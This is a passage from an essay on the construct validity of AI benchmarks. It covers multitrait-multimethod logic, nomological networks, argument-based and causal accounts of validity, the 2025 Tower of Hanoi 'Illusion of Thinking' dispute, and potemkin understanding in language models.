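Real tests often do worse. Campbell and Fiske reviewed the tables they could find in the psychology of their day, and the measurement method usually accounted for more of the variance than the trait did. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but they hadn't set out to find bad examples.

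Multiple choice and open answers are also fairly similar methods, since both use short written questions with checkable answers. A skill that helps with all such questions would raise every correlation in the table. Campbell and Fiske's second check would still work, because it compares correlations that the shared skill would raise by about the same amount, but the 0.64 on its own would be weaker evidence.

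### When the capabilities don't separate

Now suppose that reasoning and knowledge rise and fall together perfectly across the same systems, with everything else unchanged.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open answer | Knowledge, open answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
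| Reasoning, open answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | (0.90) | |
| Knowledge, open answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | (0.90) |

The two reasoning tests still correlate at 0.64, so an evaluator who reported only that figure would have the same evidence as before that both tests measure reasoning. But the multiple-choice reasoning test now correlates just as strongly with the open-answer knowledge test as with the other reasoning test, and more strongly with the multiple-choice knowledge test, so discriminant validity has failed.

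Campbell and Fiske's classic real example is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. It had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, as did a companion test of mental alertness. The three social-intelligence parts correlated with one another at 0.28 on average, and with mental-alertness parts of a different type at 0.33. A score on one part of the social-intelligence test therefore predicted the other parts of that test slightly less well than it predicted the different parts of the mental-alertness test.

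When AI benchmarks share a strong general factor, a high correlation between two of them is not enough to show that both measure reasoning. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor. If that factor alone explains the correlations, any two of the benchmarks correlate at 0.76² = 0.58 or more, whatever their names, so a correlation of 0.6 between two "reasoning" benchmarks is what we would expect from any pair in the set. To support a separate claim about reasoning, the two would have to correlate more strongly with each other than with knowledge benchmarks in the same format.

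If reasoning and knowledge scores rise and fall together across systems, they can support the claim that system A is more capable in general than system B, but not the more specific claim that A reasons better. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things, since a developer's spending on training may raise both. To separate the two, evaluators need systems that are strong in one and weak in the other, such as small models with extensive training in problem-solving and little factual knowledge.

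Newer models may already have provided some of that variation. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023–2024, but only 64% once the sample included models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but the size of the drop suggests that discriminant validity, like reliability, depends on which systems are sampled.

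Even when a general factor is dominant, it can be difficult to identify the capability it represents. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, four tests covered knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, with each subject tested in words and in pictures. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the question format for just over a fifth, and the subject for just over a tenth. The general factor could reflect useful competence, perhaps from experience in a workshop, but it could equally reflect things that all four tests shared, such as multiple-choice answers and the motivation to do well. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the factor "remains uninterpretable" until researchers add methods and traits that differ more.

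An evaluator can show that a reasoning test overlaps little with particular tests of knowledge, but can't show that it differs from tests of every other capability. It might still measure how well a model follows instructions.

### Validity as a place in a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a measure valid and argues that the oldest, from Cronbach and Meehl, suits language models best. In their account, saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws may connect constructs with observations, constructs with each other, or observations with each other, and at least some must involve observations. Together they form a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

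"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the example of an invented test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation could also mean the test measures academic ambition. But the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and hardly at all with their career aims. Of the two explanations, only a theory of anxiety can account for all of these results.

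Cronbach and Meehl think of validity as a matter of degree, and sometimes they can put limits on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, at least 0.60² = 36% seems relevant. The share due to creativity is somewhere between 36% and 84%. (The lower limit is tentative, because the test and the task might share something irrelevant.)

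Borsboom objects that a network gives a term meaning but doesn't guarantee that the term refers to anything. He also doubts that many psychological terms have networks detailed enough to pick out a single attribute. For example, Thomson's pool of small abilities predicts the same correlations as one general ability, so a network based only on those correlations could fit either.

Freiesleben replies that psychological networks are sparse partly because it is hard to give the same people many different tests, whereas a language model can easily take hundreds. And if a capability causes the scores, it will also produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition.

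There is also a practical worry that AI researchers would be adopting a method that psychologists have mostly praised without using. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

### Validity as an argument

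Samuel Messick (1989) and Michael Kane (2013) treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. In Kane's version, evaluators write out the steps and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion, then check whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible, with more evidence needed for more ambitious conclusions.

Suppose a model scores 85% on a chemistry exam. An evaluator needs evidence that the exam's questions are a fair sample before concluding that the model would score about 85% on more questions of the same kind. Concluding that the model knows chemistry also requires ruling out memorised answers and trying other kinds of question. A school that wants the model to supervise laboratory work needs to know what happens when the model makes a mistake. Kane stresses that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use based on it. Rejecting a use needn't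 undermine the interpretation either, so the school could reasonably reject a model that knows chemistry very well.

The usual objection is that this makes validity too broad. If ethical and practical consequences count, it is hard to say when anyone has established that a test measures something. Freiesleben adds that the account gives evaluators little help in working out what a complex construct is.

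Kane's position can answer the second complaint. He distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs and says that inferences about the latter usually need a nomological network. The argument would then set out what has to be supported, and the network would give terms like "reasoning" their meaning. The first two accounts therefore seem more complementary than opposed, which Freiesleben partly accepts.

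### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017), in *Validity and Truth*, restate the idea in terms of truth, calling a test valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

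This account separates validity from the evidence for it, so correlations can be evidence that a test is valid but can't make it valid. A thermometer works if temperature moves the mercury, even if its maker has a false theory of heat and has never checked it against another instrument. The account also leaves consequences out of the definition of validity, so a valid test remains valid when someone uses it harmfully.

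Freiesleben's objection is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies:

- Researchers might find the internal parts of a model that produce its reasoning. Freiesleben says that such work has mostly explained narrow things, such as how models represent the Golden Gate Bridge or do addition.
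- Defenders of the account might accept that if the attribute doesn't exist, nobody can measure it. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people predict what models will do.
- They might identify the capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one task generally doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so this gives up the causal claim and leaves something close to a nomological network.

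The second reply is stronger than Freiesleben allows. A forecast can be useful without being a measurement, so someone who uses benchmark scores to predict other scores can call them predictors. Borsboom and colleagues would object only if that person also said the scores measure reasoning. The disagreement depends partly on realism about latent variables, which Borsboom and colleagues defended in their earlier article.

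The causal definition, read literally, is also too easy to satisfy. If the invented benchmark's loadings of 0.6 on reasoning and 0.5 on exposure to leaked questions are causal, variation in each causes variation in the scores, so the benchmark is valid for both reasoning and exposure to leaks. On the network account, the correlation of 0.5 with exposure counts against the benchmark and makes at least 25% of its variance irrelevant to reasoning. On the argument account, validity depends on the conclusion drawn from the scores, which may support a prediction about the same public questions but not one about new questions. Evaluators who accept the causal definition would still need a way to say how much of a score comes from the attribute they care about.

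### Freiesleben's procedure for reasoning

Freiesleben turns the network account into four steps:

1. Define the network. List the tasks that make up the capability, give them weights, and state how the capability relates to others.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Its items should represent the task and be independent of the models being tested. Two separately built benchmarks for the same task should agree, and if people will use the scores to predict something else, the benchmark should predict it.
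3. Combine the task scores into a capability score for each model, then check whether the capabilities correlate across models as the network says.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat.

Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as the starting network. The theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three layers. At the bottom are narrow abilities, which Freiesleben treats as tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or planning several moves ahead. In the middle are broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory, processing speed and visual processing. At the top is a general factor, which explains why the broad abilities correlate.

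For his worked example, Freiesleben picks two relations. Reasoning should correlate positively with working memory, and it should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Starting with the nomological network has clear advantages over the usual practice of writing a benchmark and calling it a reasoning test. If evaluators first write down that reasoning includes logic and planning, they can't present a set of sequence puzzles as a test of all reasoning. They also have to say in advance which results would count against the benchmark.

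The two example predictions would be poor checks, though. Nearly every analysis has found that capability benchmarks correlate positively across models, so almost any pair of tests would pass the first check, even a spelling test and a geography test. If tests of emotional intelligence follow the same pattern, the second prediction would probably fail however well the benchmark measured reasoning. Predictions about the relative size of correlations would be more informative. For example, if reasoning correlated at 0.75 with working memory and 0.55 with emotional intelligence, the evaluator would check whether the difference held when the test formats varied. This is Campbell and Fiske's fourth check applied to a larger network.

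Measures that share a method can also make a network look better than it is. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that gave language models human questionnaires about social attitudes. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as theory predicts; for example, sexism and racism correlated at 0.47. But the models' ranking by score did not agree with their ranking by behaviour in matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings were negatively correlated.

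One model can take many tests, as Freiesleben notes, but few models are independent of one another. An evaluator may therefore be able to draw a detailed network but not estimate its correlations precisely.

Those correlations also describe differences between models. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, 2009) gives a hypothetical example in which coffee makes every individual more neurotic, although people who drink more coffee are less neurotic than others. Similarly, a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory across models wouldn't show that improving a model's working memory improves its reasoning.

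### Human theory, machine data

A theory of human abilities may be wrong about language models. Freiesleben acknowledges this but gives two reasons to begin with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It is well developed, and people will interpret "reasoning" as they do when they talk about each other, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one.

Reynolds distinguishes several uses of the theory that are easy to confuse. A benchmark designer can use it as a checklist to make sure that a set of tests covers more than one kind of problem, even if models don't have the same structure of abilities as people. Summarising models' scores with a factor model requires data from models. Interpreting a factor as the human ability of the same name and predicting how a model will perform at work both require further evidence. Freiesleben's procedure needs more than the checklist because its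 third step tests whether the relations in the theory hold for models.

The little evidence available is discouraging, because Ilić and Gignac could not get the theory's groupings to fit language models' scores. Their benchmarks were not designed to test the theory, so this was a rather unfair test, but a better one would require the benchmarks that Freiesleben wants people to build.

Suppose such benchmarks exist, and reasoning turns out to be unrelated to working memory across models. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test of the prediction. We can't tell from the data which is right. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but it becomes a way to protect the theory unless researchers say when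 they will stop blaming the benchmarks. The theory was developed for humans and also has little support in language models, so there is little reason to trust either the theory or the benchmarks over the other.

Evaluators can narrow down whether the theory or the benchmarks are responsible for an unexpected result by testing each separately. If two independently built working-memory benchmarks agree with each other, and both detect a change when the evaluator deliberately limits how much text a model can use, the benchmarks are less likely to be at fault. If the two disagree, it is too early to revise the theory.

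Freiesleben gives the example of a model that is extremely good at reasoning and very poor at working memory. One such model doesn't contradict a positive correlation between the two abilities. If the correlation is 0.6 and scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of the models that are two standard deviations above average in reasoning will be below average in working memory. Such models count against the theory only if they are more common than it predicts.

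Revising the network is a particular problem for Freiesleben because, on his account, the network gives the construct its meaning, so changing it changes what "reasoning" means. Keeping the human network preserves the word's familiar meaning, which was the reason for starting with a human theory, but the predictions may fail for language models. Researchers could adjust the network until it fits the models, and the predictions may then succeed, but readers will still assume the familiar meaning. Researchers who make large changes should probably use a new name.

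They would also need new data, which Cronbach and Meehl insist on after any revision, because otherwise the researcher may just have fitted the theory to the quirks of the first sample. Cronbach and Meehl allow test developers to blame the theory when it disagrees with their test, but warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developers then work with a better theory. For people who use a test, however, the burden of proof is on the test, and strongly negative results are a reason to stop using it until somebody finds the fault.

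Freiesleben makes a good case for writing down a network before building a reasoning benchmark, but a weaker case that networks are enough. If the predictions come true, evaluators have reason to use the word "reasoning" for a pattern in the scores, but they still don't know what produces the pattern. Finding out will take experiments on how models reach their answers.

### From GPQA to general reasoning

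Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the argument account to AI benchmarks. They begin with the claim someone wants to make, which can be about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, while a construct is something like mathematical reasoning. The further the claim is from what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. If a system can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably solve textbook exercises in linear algebra. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs much more evidence.

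They apply this to GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, with claims of increasing breadth:

| Claim from a high GPQA score | Extra evidence it needs | What Salaudeen and colleagues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system answers multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry accurately | That the questions cover the subjects, and that the result holds in other settings | Experts wrote the questions, but some topics may be missing and nobody had compared the results with other science tests |
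| The system answers scientific questions accurately in general | That GPQA scores predict results on other scientific questions | Human experts' accuracy gives a standard for comparison, but there was no evidence that scores predict later performance |
| The system has a general ability to reason | That GPQA measures reasoning, all of it and nothing else | It was unclear whether GPQA covers the parts of reasoning, agrees with other reasoning tests, or can be told apart from knowledge and memorisation |

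The same score can support the first claim fairly well and the last one hardly at all. Assessing each claim separately is more useful than a single verdict on whether GPQA is valid, because most people who cite a benchmark have a particular claim in mind and didn't design the test. Salaudeen and colleagues' ratings of the evidence are their own judgements, and they considered only what the original GPQA paper reported. Even the narrowest claim depends on the answer key, which Hu and colleagues' method gives some reason to check.

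Salaudeen and colleagues say that evaluators need a nomological network to support the broadest claim, and that no explicit one exists yet for AI constructs. Their framework can therefore show that the evidence for "general reasoning" is incomplete, but not what complete evidence would be. This supports Freiesleben's complaint about the argument account. Evaluators can still assess the first two claims without answering his question, because neither claim mentions reasoning.

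### Supported steps that don't form a chain

Evidence about AI systems usually comes from several groups. A developer runs a benchmark, researchers study what the benchmark measures, and a customer tests a product built on the model. Reynolds argues that each step can be well supported even if the conclusion drawn from all of them is not.

In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable. If the tool misses an important case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos are seriously incomplete. Both results can still be correct, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations. The two studies concern different systems, tasks and kinds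 of error, which is easy to miss when both are described as "legal work".

Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) later tested such tools and found hallucinations in responses to more than 17% of queries.

Steps can fail to combine even when they concern the same systems and the same tasks. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one after review. The quantity the customer wants is

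P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study may estimate how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, P(D | B). Another may estimate how often defects survive review, P(Z | D). The formula needs P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives for a system with that score. The two studies can be combined safely only if review works equally well whatever the score.

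Suppose a high-scoring and a low-scoring system each draft 1,000 memos, and reviewers check them for defects. The high-scoring system produces 100 defective drafts and the low-scoring system 400. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and reviewers catch all 400 of its defective drafts. The high-scoring system mostly omits cases, and reviewers catch only 50 of its 100. Despite its better benchmark score, the high-scoring system therefore delivers 50 defective memos, while the low-scoring system delivers none. Reviewers catch 90% of the defective drafts overall, but applying that rate to each system would wrongly predict 10 defective memos from the high-scoring system and 40 from the low-scoring one.

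Reynolds concedes that Kane's account already allows for all this, since a complete argument would include the assumptions that connect its steps. Kane also says that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Reynolds adds that somebody first has to check that the steps connect, which is easy to forget when different organisations produced them.

The relations in a nomological network also may not hold for a new system. Suppose evaluators establish that GPQA measures reasoning and that reasoning predicts research success among the models they studied. A laboratory that wants to use a newer model with search tools and human supervision still has to show that the relation holds for that combination.

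The laboratory could instead test the whole arrangement directly on a sample of its own work. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the new evidence replaces the chain of inference from the benchmark score. It is often the better option for a decision about one use, and it doesn't require a definition of reasoning. But a good result wouldn't show that the model reasons well or that its benchmark score had predicted the success. The study would include only one system, so the benchmark score would be the same for every task and couldn't explain why some tasks succeed and others fail.

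## Reasoning and understanding as contested targets

Two evaluators can agree on every score a model gets and still disagree about whether it reasons. They may disagree about the measure, perhaps because one suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data. Or they may mean different things by "reasons", in which case a better test won't help until they define the word.

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a way to separate disagreements about a concept from disagreements about how to measure it, and Hanna Wallach and colleagues applied it to AI evaluation in 2025. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "reasoning", including meanings that conflict. The defined concept is the one meaning a researcher picks and writes down. Indicators are the observations the researcher takes as evidence of the defined concept,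 and scores are the results for particular systems. People who pick different definitions disagree about the concept, while people who accept the same definition but dispute the indicators or scores disagree about the measure, which more evidence can often resolve.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give an example of each kind of change. They would change the concept of emotional intelligence for AI systems by dropping awareness of one's own emotions and keeping the ability to recognise and respond to other people's. Their second example changes only an indicator. They point out that quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people but not in AI, since small models usually run faster than large ones.

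### Two definitions of understanding

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI system understands what a haiku is (a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables). Under a performance-based definition, the system understands haiku if it gets nearly all tasks involving them right, including unfamiliar ones. Under a definition based on inner organization, it understands haiku if it uses the same internal rule about lines and syllables to define, write and judge them.

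For the performance definition, the evaluator needs a wide sample of tasks. For the inner-organization definition, the evaluator needs evidence about what happens inside the system, such as whether disabling one mechanism spoils all the tasks at once. Here are three invented systems, with 95% as the pass mark for performance:

| System | How it produces answers | Correct answers | Understands, by performance | Understands, by inner organization |
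| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One rule for every task | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| B | Thousands of unrelated shortcuts | 96% | Yes | No |
| C | One rule for every task, with frequent slips in writing out the answer | 70% | No | Yes |

A and B have the same score, but the definitions classify B differently. More haiku tasks would help only if the shortcuts failed on some of them. If no such task exists, the remaining disagreement is purely about the concept.

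### The puzzle dispute of 2025

A 2025 dispute about reasoning involved both kinds of disagreement. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Each model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them all. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000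 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

Models that reason in writing before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, did better than their ordinary versions on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of every model fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack reasoning abilities that generalise to more complex problems.

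*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that the study included River Crossing puzzles with no solution. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Models scored zero on these versions even if they correctly answered that the puzzles were impossible, so those zeros don't show a failure of reasoning under any definition of the term.

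The other flaw was the limit on output. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which is more than the limit. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues that the models cut their answers short because they were bad at judging how long their answers could be. Some had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

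In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They also reported where the first wrong move occurred, which was typically around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves for ten. The models therefore made mistakes long before they ran out of output tokens, which seems a good answer to the point about output limits.

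Later experiments support that answer. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time with a tool that showed it the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse.

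Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. With a boat that size, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this solves the 100-pair puzzle in 197 crossings without any actor leaving their agent. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and success with 100 pairs is weak evidence of planning.

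### Failed reasoning or accumulated slips

A sudden collapse looks like evidence that a model never grasped the puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, make this inference explicit: genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and pattern matching should fail abruptly. But a formula in the same paper predicts an abrupt fall from steady performance. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, and the solution has L moves, then

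P(whole solution correct) = pᴸ

For a solver with p = 0.995, which makes one mistake in 200 moves at every size of puzzle, the results are

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a fully correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The solver is as accurate on each Tower of Hanoi move with ten disks as with five. Its score falls sharply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right.

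Random slips at a steady rate would explain another of Shojaee and colleagues' observations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which they considered inconsistent. Random slips would often produce that pattern in single runs, though it would be less likely in averages over many attempts.

The formula is too simple, however. Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks, so the slips don't come just from unlucky sampling. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits their data badly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of earlier text, add up over a long task until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes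 something wrong. Their formula has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt contained a simple rule for choosing the next disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and it followed the predicted curve. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, but it did once the prompt told the model to use a particular method. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers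 of different lengths. A good fit doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism, because other kinds of accumulating error could produce similar curves.

Both teams gave the models an algorithm and found that accuracy still collapsed, but they drew opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues saw a further limit on reasoning, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. Raju and Netrapalli took the result as evidence that reasoning was not the problem, since the models no longer had to work out what to do.

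This disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Shojaee and colleagues count the execution of logical steps as part of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues go further and define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from the start to the goal, so one wrong move in 1,023 is a failure by definition. Raju and Netrapalli use the word to mean working out a method. No further result on these puzzles could show which usage is right, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can run a long calculation unaided should care about exact execution, whether or not it counts as reasoning.

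*LEAD* (2026) describes a version of the test that gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks. Losing track of the disks can't explain all the errors, because Su and colleagues' tool displayed the position after every move.

### Programs, tools and the Chinese room

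Lawsen also changed the indicator by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Asking for a program avoids the problem of long outputs, but the score could then overstate reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recall the program without working anything out.

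Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools partly for this reason. They also appeal to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. The comparison assumes that correct outputs are not enough, which fits a definition based on inner organization. But it counts equally against their own accuracy scores, because someone with a rulebook could also write out 1,023 correct moves.

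*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system built from language models that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Repeated checking can achieve this even with fallible models. If a model gets a step wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among nine attempts is wrong less than once in 80 million steps. Whether this counts as reasoning by a language model depends on whether the definition covers the model alone or the system around it.

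The failures in the original study therefore have different explanations:

| Failure | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | The test: no solution exists |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | The test, at least in part: the answer doesn't fit within the limit |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 8 to 12 disks | The models: they make mistakes over long sequences, which counts against reasoning only if reasoning includes exact execution |
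| River Crossing, three pairs, boat for two | The models: the puzzle is solvable in 11 moves, so length is no excuse |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the models of early 2025, but it doesn't apply to all of them, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with a two-person boat.

### Newer models

In a paper from April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. The leading models have changed since then, so the sizes at which these six failed are probably out of date.

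*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an average score of 98.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 on research-level questions in quantum field theory. Weaker models mostly made conceptual errors, applying the wrong physics. Stronger models rarely did this. Instead, they miscalculated, gave a familiar textbook result in place of the required one, or answered a slightly different question.

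Some of the remaining failures on such tests are caused by flaws in the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers and found broken evaluations and leading benchmarks close to their ceiling. The persistent mistakes they confirmed differed in kind. On one question from Humanity's Last Exam, all four attempts found the correct numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of the sum of the numbers. On another, all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where fragments of a projectile land, which is wrong because the fragments can land at different times. Both answers score zero, but only the projectile answer suggests a gap in understanding the physics.

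### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that correct answers can give the illusion of understanding. They reason that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch the mistake. For example, somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write incorrect haiku.

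They formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation found among humans that gets all of them right. A language model might get every keystone question right and still differ from f* elsewhere, because its misunderstandings need not be human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting mistakes potemkins, after the fake villages. (This is the problem of measurement invariance again, applied to a single concept.)

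Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

Mancoridis and colleagues report rates of 0.55 for judging and 0.40 each for writing and editing. They doubled the error rate for judging so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 27% of the judgements wrong and 40% of the other two tasks. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

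Another test fits the inner-organization definition more closely. Models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate session which of the two it was. If a model uses the same notion of the concept for both tasks, its answers should match, but overall about 11% did not (the published score is 0.22, which is also doubled).

For two of the models, the definitions give opposite rankings:

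| Model | Errors in editing | Contradicted its own example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | About 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | About 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer mistakes when it used the concepts, but DeepSeek-R1 was far more consistent. Someone who defines understanding by performance would rate Claude higher, while someone who cares about whether a model has a single coherent notion of a concept, even a wrong one, might favor DeepSeek. Consistency is only indirect evidence of a model's internal organization, since a model could contradict itself through random error.

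Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that one definition is too weak a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula before deciding that the student understood it. When they added correct judgements to the keystone, success on further questions rose only modestly. But their standard for success was strict, because a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and one that gets 95% of such questions right would pass only 60% of the time.

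Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. A potemkin is by definition a pattern of answers that no human would give, so the most important comparison is with how often people who can define the concepts make mistakes on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues don't report this. They answer the objection with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which supports their reading of those examples but not of the overall rates. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a borderline Reddit post is an instance of it.

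The framework also does not account for random error. It treats a model's interpretation as a fixed function, so any wrong answer after a correct definition counts as a potemkin. If a model understood every concept perfectly but made random errors on 10% of its answers, its potemkin rate would be 10%. Repeating each question in fresh sessions would separate random errors from lasting misconceptions.

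The same problem affects an automated version of the test, in which models wrote and answered new questions related to ones from MMLU and then graded the answers. The rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. But the rate includes mistakes of all kinds, even slips, so it may not be a lower bound on misunderstanding.

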